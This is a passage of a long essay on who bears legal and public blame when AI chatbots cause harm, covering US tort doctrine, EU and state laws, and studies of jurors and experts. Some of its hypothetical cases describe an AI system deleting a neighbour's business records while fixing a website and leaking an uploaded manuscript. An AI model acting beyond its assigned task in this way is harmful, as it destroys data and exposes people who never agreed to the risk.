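In California, where dozens of ChatGPT lawsuits are pending, a company that claims misuse as a defense must prove that the use was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A victim's ordinary carelessness can reduce the damages for a defective product but does not defeat the claim, as the California Supreme Court held in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). In that case, a driver died after his car hit a barrier, the door flew open and he was thrown out. His family blamed the door latch. General Motors replied that he had not worn his seat belt or locked the door, and had been drinking.

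Foreseeable misuse alone doesn't make a product defective. A knife maker can foresee stabbings, but nobody can design a useful kitchen knife that won't cut people. The victim still has to show a defect, often by pointing to a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. The Raines' lawyers cite ChatGPT's earlier rule of refusing to discuss self-harm as a safer design.

When a criminal causes the injury, the company can argue that the crime, not its own conduct, was the legal cause. Courts generally reject this argument if the risk of such a crime was what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken street door after several burglaries can still be liable for the next one. Rinkerman (2026), in *Is Your AI a "Guilty Party" in Civil and Criminal Cases?*, describes how Vandana Joshi's lawyers use this reasoning in her suit over the Florida State University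 shooting. They allege that ChatGPT had no proper way of passing dangerous conversations to a human. They also allege negligent entrustment, the rule that applies to someone who lends a car to a drunk friend, because OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account. But a car owner can usually see who is taking the keys, so this claim depends heavily on what OpenAI knew about the gunman.

A company that alleges overreliance is usually saying that the victim was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test for negligence compares the burden of a precaution with the average harm it would prevent. A warning can help the company answer a claim that it failed to warn, and can also make a user who ignored it look more careless. A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, but a particular wrong answer is rarely obvious.

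Prescription drug makers can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then advises the patient. The developer in the methotrexate case might argue by analogy that it met its own duty by warning the clinic. That argument would be weak for a patient who asked the chatbot for advice late in the evening, with no doctor involved.

With addiction, the plaintiff alleges a defective design, and the company may reply that the plaintiff assumed the risk. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the company can be made to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. To show assumption of risk, the company must prove that the person understood the danger and freely chose to face it. Most states now treat such a choice, if unreasonable, as a form of fault that reduces the award. The company's lawyer will focus on early use, when the plaintiff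 could easily have closed the app, and the plaintiff's lawyer will focus on later use, when stopping had become harder. K.G.M., who started using YouTube at 6, could hardly have made an informed choice at either stage.

A patient injured because a monitoring nurse was complacent could sue the nurse, but would probably sue the clinic, because employers are liable for employees' negligence at work. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two, so the employee's share raised the employer's total to 64 percent, above the state's 60 percent threshold for making one defendant liable for the others' shares as well. The clinic also couldn't defend giving the nurse 300 conversations to monitor merely by showing that other clinics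 do the same. In 1932 Judge Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution.

The developer has more to gain than the clinic from the word "complacency". The developer doesn't employ the nurse, so in many states any fault that jurors assign to her reduces the damages it owes.

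### One loss, several awards

Suppose a man rewires a hot tub that he shares with his neighbour, following faulty instructions from a chatbot. The neighbour feels a tingle in the water, asks the same chatbot whether that is safe, and gets back in when it answers yes. The shock costs her $1 million in treatment and lost earnings. A jury puts 40 percent of the fault on her, 35 percent on the chatbot's developer and 25 percent on the man.

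Under pure comparative fault, a judge deducts her 40 percent and awards her $600,000. Under contributory negligence, the older rule, she gets nothing if she was at all at fault. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still use this rule, as does the District of Columbia for most accidents.

Another rule determines who pays the $600,000. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer owes $350,000 and the man $250,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $600,000 from the developer, which may then try to recover $250,000 from the man. The difference matters most when one defendant can't pay, and in AI cases that defendant will often be the other user. Some states split the missing share among everyone else in proportion to fault. Here the developer would cover 35/75 of the man's $250,000, or about $117,000, and she would bear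 the rest.

| Rule, if the man has no money | Developer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, several liability | $350,000 | $650,000 |
| Comparative fault, missing share split by fault | $467,000 | $533,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Most states reduce a victim's award by her percentage of the fault, but give her nothing once that percentage reaches a threshold. In states with a 50 percent bar, she gets nothing if she is half or more at fault.

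Suppose the developer's lawyer reminds the jury that the developer told users, in a line under every answer, to consult an electrician, and says anyone should know to get out of water that tingles. The accident is the same, but the jurors now see her as a user who ignored a warning rather than one who was reassured. They put 50 percent of the fault on her, 30 percent on the developer and 20 percent on the man. Under pure comparative fault or a 51 percent bar, her award falls from $600,000 to $500,000. Under a 50 percent bar, it falls to zero. The first nine extra points of fault would each have cost her $10,000, and the tenth costs her the remaining $510,000.

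The bar applies only to the victim's own fault. A company can therefore gain much more by persuading jurors that the victim overrelied on a chatbot than by persuading them that somebody else did. The victims of the Key Largo crash could still collect from Tesla, although the jury put more of the fault on the driver.

California uses pure comparative fault, so a jury applying its law to the ChatGPT suits could reduce an award because of the victim's fault, but finding the victim 50 percent at fault would not eliminate the award. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. The neighbour's $1 million loss was all economic, so in California she could collect $600,000 from the developer.

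### Whether a chatbot is a product

A company can avoid many of these arguments if a court decides that its chatbot isn't a product. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, generally covers products but not services. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that courts have long treated software as a service. The California court handling the social media cases ruled in 2023 that platforms were not products for this purpose, but it let the negligence claims continue, and K.G.M. later won on negligence. Losing the product argument therefore makes a victim's case harder but doesn't necessarily end it.

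In Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, Judge Anne Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it. Rinkerman contrasts two of the earlier cases Conway drew on. In one, a mother said the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its ideas. In the other, a man struck by a Lyft driver blamed the design of the drivers' app, and the court treated the app as a product.

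Conway's distinction between an app's features and the ideas it expresses favours some frames over others. Evening messages and endless conversations are features, so a lawyer can describe addiction as the result of a defect fairly easily. A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer looks more like an idea. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product. A patient who followed ChatGPT's advice will argue that it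 is more like a chart, against OpenAI's claim that it is more like the book.

Defence lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield take the official name of the combined California suits, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", as a further sign that courts accept the product theory. A case title is very weak evidence of that, and OpenAI still disputes the point.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230, which protects platforms from suits over users' posts, covers information from "another information content provider". The words in a ChatGPT answer don't come from another person in the ordinary sense, and the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible for creating information, even in part. A developer can reply that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to the user's prompt. That argument seems weak when a chatbot writes someone a personal schedule for stopping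 epilepsy medicine, but more plausible when it summarises a web page.

Victims can also try to avoid Section 230 by blaming a product's design instead of what its users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a car that reached more than 120 miles per hour, and the parents said many young users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because it concerned Snap's own design rather than anyone's post. The case also shows how closely misuse and design can be connected, because the parents said the filter encouraged speeding, which was plainly misuse.

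The First Amendment, which protects free speech, raises a similar problem. Character Technologies argued that courts had dismissed earlier suits over harmful music, films and games. Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Garcia's case then settled, so no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The roles of both laws remain unresolved, according to Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), and plaintiffs who overcome these defences will still have to prove injury, causation and, often, a feasible alternative design.

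A company that wins on either ground could pay no damages even if the victim did nothing wrong, so it may never need to blame the user.

### The case for putting more on developers

Negligence law can leave a victim without compensation even when nobody blames the victim. Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) considers people who act on an AI system's advice, such as a doctor who follows a recommended diagnosis. A user is normally negligent only if a reasonable person could have foreseen the danger, and users often can't foresee which answer will be wrong or see how the system reached it. They also have limited ability to supervise a machine. A court may therefore fairly conclude that the user acted reasonably, in which case the victim is compensated only if someone else is liable.

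In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identified nine roles that a person can have in an automated system, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and taking the blame. Lawmakers often require a human without deciding which role they want filled, and they neglect what the role needs. The nurse needs time and authority if the clinic employs her to catch errors, but neither if it employs her so that someone is accountable on paper. Crootof, Kaminski and Price wanted regulators to treat the person and the machine as one system, which would make it harder to consider the nurse's mistake on its own.

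Economists have a different argument for developer liability. Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Suppose a million people use a chatbot whose electrical advice causes ten injuries a year, each costing $1 million. The developer could prevent all ten with a filter costing $2 million a year. The users could prevent them by each spending $20 worth of time a year checking answers, which would cost $20 million in total. If the developer must pay for the injuries, it will buy the filter. If the users must bear the cost, each faces an average loss of $10 and won't spend $20 to avoid it, so the injuries continue.

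The answer changes when the user has information that the developer lacks. In the hot tub case, the neighbour could feel the current and could have got out of the water with almost no effort. A developer can still train its chatbot to tell anyone who reports a tingle to get out, so both may be able to prevent the same accident easily.

Insurance is another reason to favour strict liability. Nguyen and colleagues quote Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle that a manufacturer can insure the risk of injury and spread it "among the public as a cost of doing business". A developer with hundreds of millions of users can do this more easily than one injured patient.

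### The case against wide liability

A developer that must pay for all the harm its chatbot does can't collect payment for all the good it does. If free medical advice sends a thousand people to hospital in time and harms one other person, that person may sue, while the developer may earn little from the people it helped. It might then decide to refuse all medical questions. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine similarly drove several American makers out of the market in the 1980s, and in 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation fund to keep the others producing.

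Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell extended the objection to common products in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already give makers reasons to be careful, and estimated that each dollar a victim receives costs roughly another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Their argument is weaker for chatbots than for cars or drugs, because regulators have done much less and users can't easily compare error rates before choosing a product. But the legal costs would be at least as high, since proving why a language model gave a particular answer requires expensive experts.

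UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* also argues that unclear rules could deter startups in particular. OpenAI can keep a large legal department, while a small company with a safer product may be unable to risk a single trial. Clearer rules would help, even if strict.

Broad liability for developers might also make users careless. The usual remedy is to reduce the award when the victim was at fault, which preserves the developer's incentive to improve its product and the user's incentive to check it. Pure comparative fault reduces the award in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. The 50 percent bar works badly because a developer that a jury found half responsible can end up paying nothing.

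The arguments for developer liability seem strongest for dangers that only the developer can measure or remove, and weakest for general information that people could once have looked up in a book. But most of the evidence on either side comes from older products. Almost no American case about chatbot harm has reached a verdict, so nobody can yet tell how much liability would change what developers release.

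### The EU's new product liability law

European lawmakers have settled several questions that American courts are still debating. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. The directive's explanatory notes state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The notes also treat some misuse as foreseeable use, including "a lack of concentration" in someone operating a machine and the predictable behaviour of children.

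The corrected text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. If the victim was at fault, a court may reduce or refuse the award.

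Applied to the hot tub, this means the developer could not deduct the man's 25 percent, although it might be able to recover some of the money from him under national law. The neighbour's 40 percent could still reduce her damages, by an amount that depends on national law. In Europe, then, showing that someone was "complacent" does little to reduce what a developer owes unless that person was also the one hurt. If the chatbot in the methotrexate case was defective, for example, the nurse's failure to catch the error would not reduce what its developer owed the patient.

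The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely. Contract terms cannot limit the maker's liability to the victim. Companies still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

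The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. A person whose compulsive chatbot use led to diagnosed depression could therefore claim for the depression if a defect in the chatbot caused it, even though no diagnostic manual lists chatbot addiction.

Wrong advice may be harder to bring under the directive, whose notes also exclude information as such, including the contents of e-books. An Austrian newspaper once told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, under the old law, that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Judges will have to decide whether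 a wrong dose from a chatbot counts as a software defect or as inaccurate information, like the newspaper's advice.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's rule on misuse is more favorable to developers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination cases about automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for".

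Suppose a landlord uses a tenant-screening program to choose employees, and the program unlawfully rejects older applicants. If the developer never offered it for hiring, the landlord alone is liable under this rule, even if the developer could easily have foreseen the use. Under the EU directive, by contrast, liability depends on whether the use was foreseeable. Colorado's terms "marketed" and "advertised" are broad, though, so a developer that advertises a program for hiring can't escape liability by forbidding that use in the small print. The Colorado law also leaves other claims against developers intact, gives companies no new ground for blaming the applicant, and generally cancels contracts that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other.

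The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm". In a letter supporting the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) called this a clarification of what even the bill's opponents thought the law should be. But according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, argued that the bill would stifle innovation and increase liability.

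The law expressly lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person. So OpenAI can still argue that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, though it can't tell a jury that ChatGPT acted independently. Because the law stops companies from blaming the machine, it may even give them more reason to blame the user.

### Proposals in Congress

No U.S. federal law yet settles these questions. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and hold developers strictly liable for those that are unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Developers would not have to warn users of obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18. Terms of service could not waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability.

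The bill has no rule on the victim's fault, so state rules such as the 50 percent bar would presumably still apply. It also defines "deployer" to include people who use AI for themselves, and makes them liable like developers if they cause harm by intentionally misusing a system. The man with the hot tub would probably escape this liability, because he followed the chatbot's instructions, but a fraudster who cloned a voice might not. If both a developer and a deployer are at fault, the bill makes them "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of harm that each caused, which taken literally is closer to several liability.

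Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it is still in the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Newer proposals focus on victims who never used the system. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want the developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A company could not easily accuse these victims of misuse or overreliance, so it would have to blame someone else.

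Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that another Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the draft could displace the new rules in Colorado and California before courts have had much chance to apply them.

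## How jurors, the public and experts divide the blame

The percentages of blame a jury assigns can decide who pays, so it matters whether a lawyer's or journalist's choice of words can change them. Researchers test this by giving people similar cases that differ in one respect, such as how the story is told or which parties they are allowed to blame.

### Stories, verbs and labels

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar reported the best-known experiments on news and responsibility in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). Paid volunteers from Long Island, New York, watched taped television news that differed between groups in only one story. Some saw an "episodic" story about a particular person, such as someone who could not afford heating. Others saw a "thematic" story about wider conditions, such as the national poverty rate. Iyengar then asked the volunteers what caused the problem and what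 would reduce it, and counted how often they named individuals or society in their answers.

Viewers of the thematic stories on poverty mostly held society responsible, while viewers of the episodic ones were more likely to hold poor people responsible. Viewers blamed the economy for unemployment whichever kind of story they saw. Framing probably has less effect when people already agree on an explanation.

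Most news about AI harms is episodic, because a lawsuit or an incident report usually concerns one person. If Iyengar's poverty result carries over, people would blame a woman who stopped taking her epilepsy medicine more after reading a story about her than after reading one about how often chatbots give wrong doses. But an episodic story can also feature a chief executive, which may shift blame away from the user. Iyengar's two kinds of story contained different facts, so his results don't show what a change of wording alone would do.

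In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010), Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people accounts of an accident that differed mainly in the form of the verbs. One test used the 2004 Super Bowl show, in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. People who read that he "ripped the costume" wanted him to pay 53 percent more in fines than people who read that "the costume ripped". The wording made a difference even to people who had watched the video. By the same logic, people should blame the company more if they read that "the chatbot gave a daily dose" than if they read that "a wrong dose appeared on the screen".

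In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that describing an AI system as an agent instead of a tool changed how participants divided credit between the artist and the people who built the system. However, the experiment concerned a painting and did not involve any harm.

None of these experiments described the same AI harm to people under two competing labels, such as "misuse" and "design flaw". Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the methotrexate case with identical facts but a different label in the opening sentence, then asking them to divide 100 points of fault among the patient, the nurse, the clinic and the company. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point shift. A shift of that size could determine whether a victim whose share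 of fault is close to a 50 percent bar recovers any damages.

### Two drivers in one car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car with two drivers, each either a human or a machine, killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made an error. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. For a machine driver, they rated either the car or the company that made it, and the researchers combined the two sets of ratings.

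When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, with no reliable difference between humans and machines. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points in each of the first two studies. A machine driving alone scored 75.6. When a human was supposed to be monitoring it, as in Tempe, the machine scored 59.5 for the same error. When the human drove and the machine was the backup, the machine's score fell to 48.5.

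The gap between human and machine was smaller in the three later studies, ranging from 2.6 to 10.7 points. The largest study, with 2,000 participants, found the smallest gap. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado seem to contradict this in *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), which found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, including in situations that were harder for a machine. But they compared machines and people driving separate cars, whereas Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine that had both failed in the same car. People may hold a machine to a higher standard when it drives alone, and still shift some of the blame to a human driver when there is one.

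If so, a company can reduce its blame by adding a human monitor, even one who makes the system no safer. This would help explain why Elish's moral crumple zones form. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology, and therefore the carmakers. He and his colleagues suggested that governments might need to set safety rules for these cars instead of leaving the standards to juries.

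The *Benavides* verdict supports only part of that prediction, because the jurors blamed the driver more but still punished Tesla.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

In ratings like these, people can blame both parties as much as they like, but when a jury divides fault, the shares must add up to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues tested this kind of division in November 2026 with 199 Americans recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. After some training in what counts as legal fault, each participant judged two of four invented cases in which every victim had lost $100,000.

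| Case | What happened | Judgements that put some fault on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 40% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his website, and it deleted his neighbour's business records | 37% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned a woman's voice and posted the recordings, and a scammer used one to trick her husband | 16% |
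| Weight-loss plan | A man with kidney disease followed an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the AI's warning to see a doctor | 10% |

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. Among those who passed the attention checks on both cases, 36 percent gave the AI some fault at least once. This was much more common in the first two cases in the table, where the AI's actions contributed to the loss.

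Some of these participants treated the AI almost as an independent worker. One gave it 65 percent of the fault for the deleted records and nothing separate to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if its deployer's settings allowed it. Participants who thought their everyday AI systems could plan or feel were only slightly more likely to blame the AI (correlations of about 0.1).

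In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, then asked them to divide the 100 points again. They wanted to see whether the AI's share would all go to the company or whether some of it would "leak" to the victim or the user.

In the manuscript case, three participants each first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One later changed this to 25, 30 and 45. The table compares that answer with two benchmarks.

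| | First answer | Company takes the AI's share | All shares grow in proportion | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10 | 10 | 11.8 | 25 |
| Company | 40 | 55 | 47.1 | 30 |
| User | 35 | 35 | 41.2 | 45 |
| AI system | 15 | – | – | – |

Absolute leakage is the combined increase in the victim's and user's shares, which here is 15 + 10 = 25 points. That is more than the AI's original 15 points because the participant also took 10 points away from the company.

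Proportional leakage allows for the growth in everyone's share when one party drops out. The three remaining shares added up to 85, so multiplying each by 100/85 restores the total to 100 and keeps their relative sizes the same. The victim's share was 13.2 points above this benchmark and the user's was 3.8 points above it, about 17 points in total.

The two measures can give different results. Another of the three participants ended with 12, 47 and 41, an absolute leakage of 8 points but no proportional leakage after rounding. The third gave all 15 points to the company, so absolute leakage was zero.

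These differences could cost the victim a lot of money. If the user cannot pay and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim of the leaked manuscript would collect $55,000 from a company that took over the AI's share, but $30,000 under the answer of 25, 30 and 45.

Across all the cases, participants had put some fault on the AI in 97 judgements. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of them (73 percent). The researchers could calculate proportional leakage for 95, and it occurred in 26 of those (27 percent).

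The 73 percent figure matters most to anyone who thinks the company should answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee. But it includes people who kept the other parties' relative shares the same, so it is weak evidence of a bias towards companies. The 27 percent figure is better evidence, though some of those participants may have changed their minds between the phases, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list. Some participants moved blame towards the company, including one who gave it the AI's whole share because "its creator should bear the burden".

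The user and the victim were different people in all four cases. The victim's share rose in 40 of the 97 judgements by the absolute measure, and in 13 of the 95 by the proportional one. In many of the ChatGPT lawsuits, the user is also the victim, so both kinds of leakage could add to the same person's share of the blame. But jurors might hesitate to assign more blame to a teenager who died.

California's law against blaming an autonomous AI has a similar effect to the second phase. The study suggests that jurors wouldn't necessarily shift all the machine's blame to the company.

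### Duties, warnings and the 50 percent bar

Before dividing the blame, participants said whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have done so. These answers predicted the order of blame fairly well. When they implied that one party was more at fault than another, that party received at least as large a share in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when participants gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time. Other factors, possibly including wording, may therefore have had a large effect on the shares.

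The weight-loss case shows how much a warning might matter. Nguyen and colleagues designed the case so that the victim would deserve about half the fault, but participants gave him an average of 64 percent. He had known about his kidney disease and ignored the AI's written advice to see a doctor. OpenAI could benefit somewhat from showing a jury that ChatGPT had repeatedly referred a user to professional help. But the diet in this case was safe and the harmful advice came from the friend, so the result is weaker evidence about a chatbot that gives a warning and then dangerous advice.

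In the third phase, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed what each defendant would owe. Some learned of rules with a sharp threshold, such as the 50 percent bar. Of the 258 judgements made under these rules, 10 crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. Without such a rule, 3 of 131 crossed it. After adjusting for participants' earlier answers, the researchers estimated that the rules raised the chance of a result favourable to the victim by about 4 percentage points.

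The participants who crossed a threshold never gave the money as their reason. One reduced a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough for the victim to be compensated, and repeated almost the same explanation as before. Another raised a company's share from 10 to 51 percent after assuming a promise about data safety that the case had not mentioned. Real juries may do something similar. Eli Best and John Donohue (2012) found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where this would bar compensation. But they compared existing verdicts, and the cases in those states may have differed in other ways.

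Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for negligent companies and users, but that would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 judgements.

Each participant read one paragraph about a case and decided alone, without hearing witnesses or lawyers. In all four cases, the victim could have done something to avoid the harm. The study therefore can't show how often real juries blame victims, but it does show that taking the AI off the list of culprits changes the other parties' shares of the blame.

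### Blame, payment and the machine

Respondents in Gabriel Lima and colleagues' *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023) held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more, according to Nguyen and colleagues' summary. People could therefore blame the methotrexate patient a good deal and still think the company should pay most of the costs.

Valerie Hans reported in *Business on Trial* (2000) that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but were also suspicious of people who claimed to be injured. She found little evidence that jurors rule against companies simply because the companies are rich. A company's lawyer who calls a plaintiff careless is therefore appealing to a suspicion many jurors already have, while the plaintiff's lawyer can appeal to the higher standard for corporations.

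Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that blaming the AI itself provides useful evidence of what went wrong, even though an AI can't pay or apologise. If people say they don't understand how a system reached its decision, its makers may have explained it badly. Complaints that nobody could overrule the system suggest that it has too much authority, and moral outrage suggests that it has violated a norm people care about.

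Their main example is a lawsuit in which families allege that UnitedHealth, an American insurer, used an algorithm with a 90 percent error rate to deny elderly patients care their doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made the decisions. A complaint that "the algorithm denied my mother's care" could lead an investigator to ask whether those reviewers were free to disagree with the algorithm.

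This is sensible advice for investigators, but Killoran and Park did not test their argument. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), another study by Lima and colleagues, casts some doubt on the link between confusion and blame. Whether an AI system could explain itself made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its designers or its users. People blamed designers and users more when the system's conduct seemed unfair or harmful.

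### What 272 experts thought

Experts on AI risk put much less responsibility on users than the mock jurors did, but they were answering a different question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to each of 24 risks and how responsible each group was for addressing them.

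The experts' median vulnerability ratings for users and members of the public affected by AI were 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Responsibility ratings were 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI on nearly every risk, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most risks. The affected public's responsibility was usually rated 2 or 3, but the paper's discussion describes users' responsibility as moderate to high for many risks.

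MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, calls this mismatch a "responsibility gap". Such a gap is normal in other industries. Airline passengers are the most exposed to a crash, but engineers and regulators have the main duty to prevent one. The researchers worry that AI has few of the enforced standards and liability rules that make engineers and manufacturers take that duty seriously.

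In the survey, responsibility meant a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. This is close to what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility, which concerns preventing the next harm. An expert could rate a developer 5 and a fraudster 2 without thinking the fraudster less blameworthy. The mock jurors were asked who was at fault for a loss that had already happened, so the findings of both studies can be correct.

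The difference is clearest for weapons and fraud. These are deliberate crimes, yet experts were especially likely to agree that developers had a high responsibility for risks of this kind. One expert said responsibility for weapons and cyberattacks should depend on who controls the systems involved, and called users "minimally responsible" because they don't control the design or the repairs. On fraud, another objected to rating regulators as highly responsible, comparing it to holding judges responsible for crimes. In their view, a regulator's job is to make somebody else address the risk.

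The survey's definition of overreliance described users who trust AI systems, rely on them or treat them as human. One expert nevertheless granted that developers have primary responsibility in some sense, but warned that the businesses that buy AI models will ignore even safeguards that work, and that those businesses would then be responsible. Another seemed to blame users, expecting most of the harm to come from "unsafe usage by people who don't understand their limitations", but also wanted safety spending on the scale of the nuclear industry's, which users could hardly provide.

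The experts were not a random sample. Many had chosen to work on AI risk, and only 9 of the 227 who named their type of employer worked for a leading AI company. The survey defined a user as any person or organisation that uses or relies on AI, which covers a patient following a chatbot's advice, a hospital and a fraudster cloning a voice. Because the survey used a single rating for "users", its results don't show how differently the experts would have judged these three.

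## How earlier technology scandals moved blame between users and makers

The experts in that survey gave developers most of the duty to prevent AI harms, but their opinions don't oblige companies to accept it. American car makers avoided such a duty for half a century, while safety campaigns told pedestrians and drivers to be more careful. Cigarette, gambling and opioid companies also blamed their customers, with mixed success.

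### Owning a problem

These industries were fighting over what the sociologist Joseph Gusfield called "ownership" of a public problem, meaning the power to define it for everyone else. *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) also separates causal responsibility for producing a harm from political responsibility for doing something about it. A government, for example, may have to deal with a flood it did not cause. Some groups try hard to avoid owning a problem because they may then have to pay for the solution.

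Gusfield's main case was drink-driving. According to Moore's *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* (2017), Gusfield thought American researchers and officials had turned it into a "drama of individualism" about a "killer drunk", blaming crashes on the motorist's moral failings and neglecting institutions and physical surroundings. Homel's *Drinking and Driving* mentions one example of such surroundings, the large suburban tavern with an even larger car park.

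Alcohol companies have an interest in blaming drinkers. *A Framing Analysis of Consultation Submissions on the WHO Global Strategy* found that private companies were the most frequent supporters of the view that the harm is caused by a minority who don't drink "responsibly". None of the submissions defined responsible drinking.

Gusfield attributed the killer-drunk story to political and ethical choices rather than objective conditions. That goes a little far, because drink was a major cause of fatal crashes. Homel cites an estimate that eliminating alcohol would have prevented about 47 percent of fatal American crashes in 1987. The choice was to treat drink as the only cause worth discussing.

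### Jaywalkers and the nut behind the wheel

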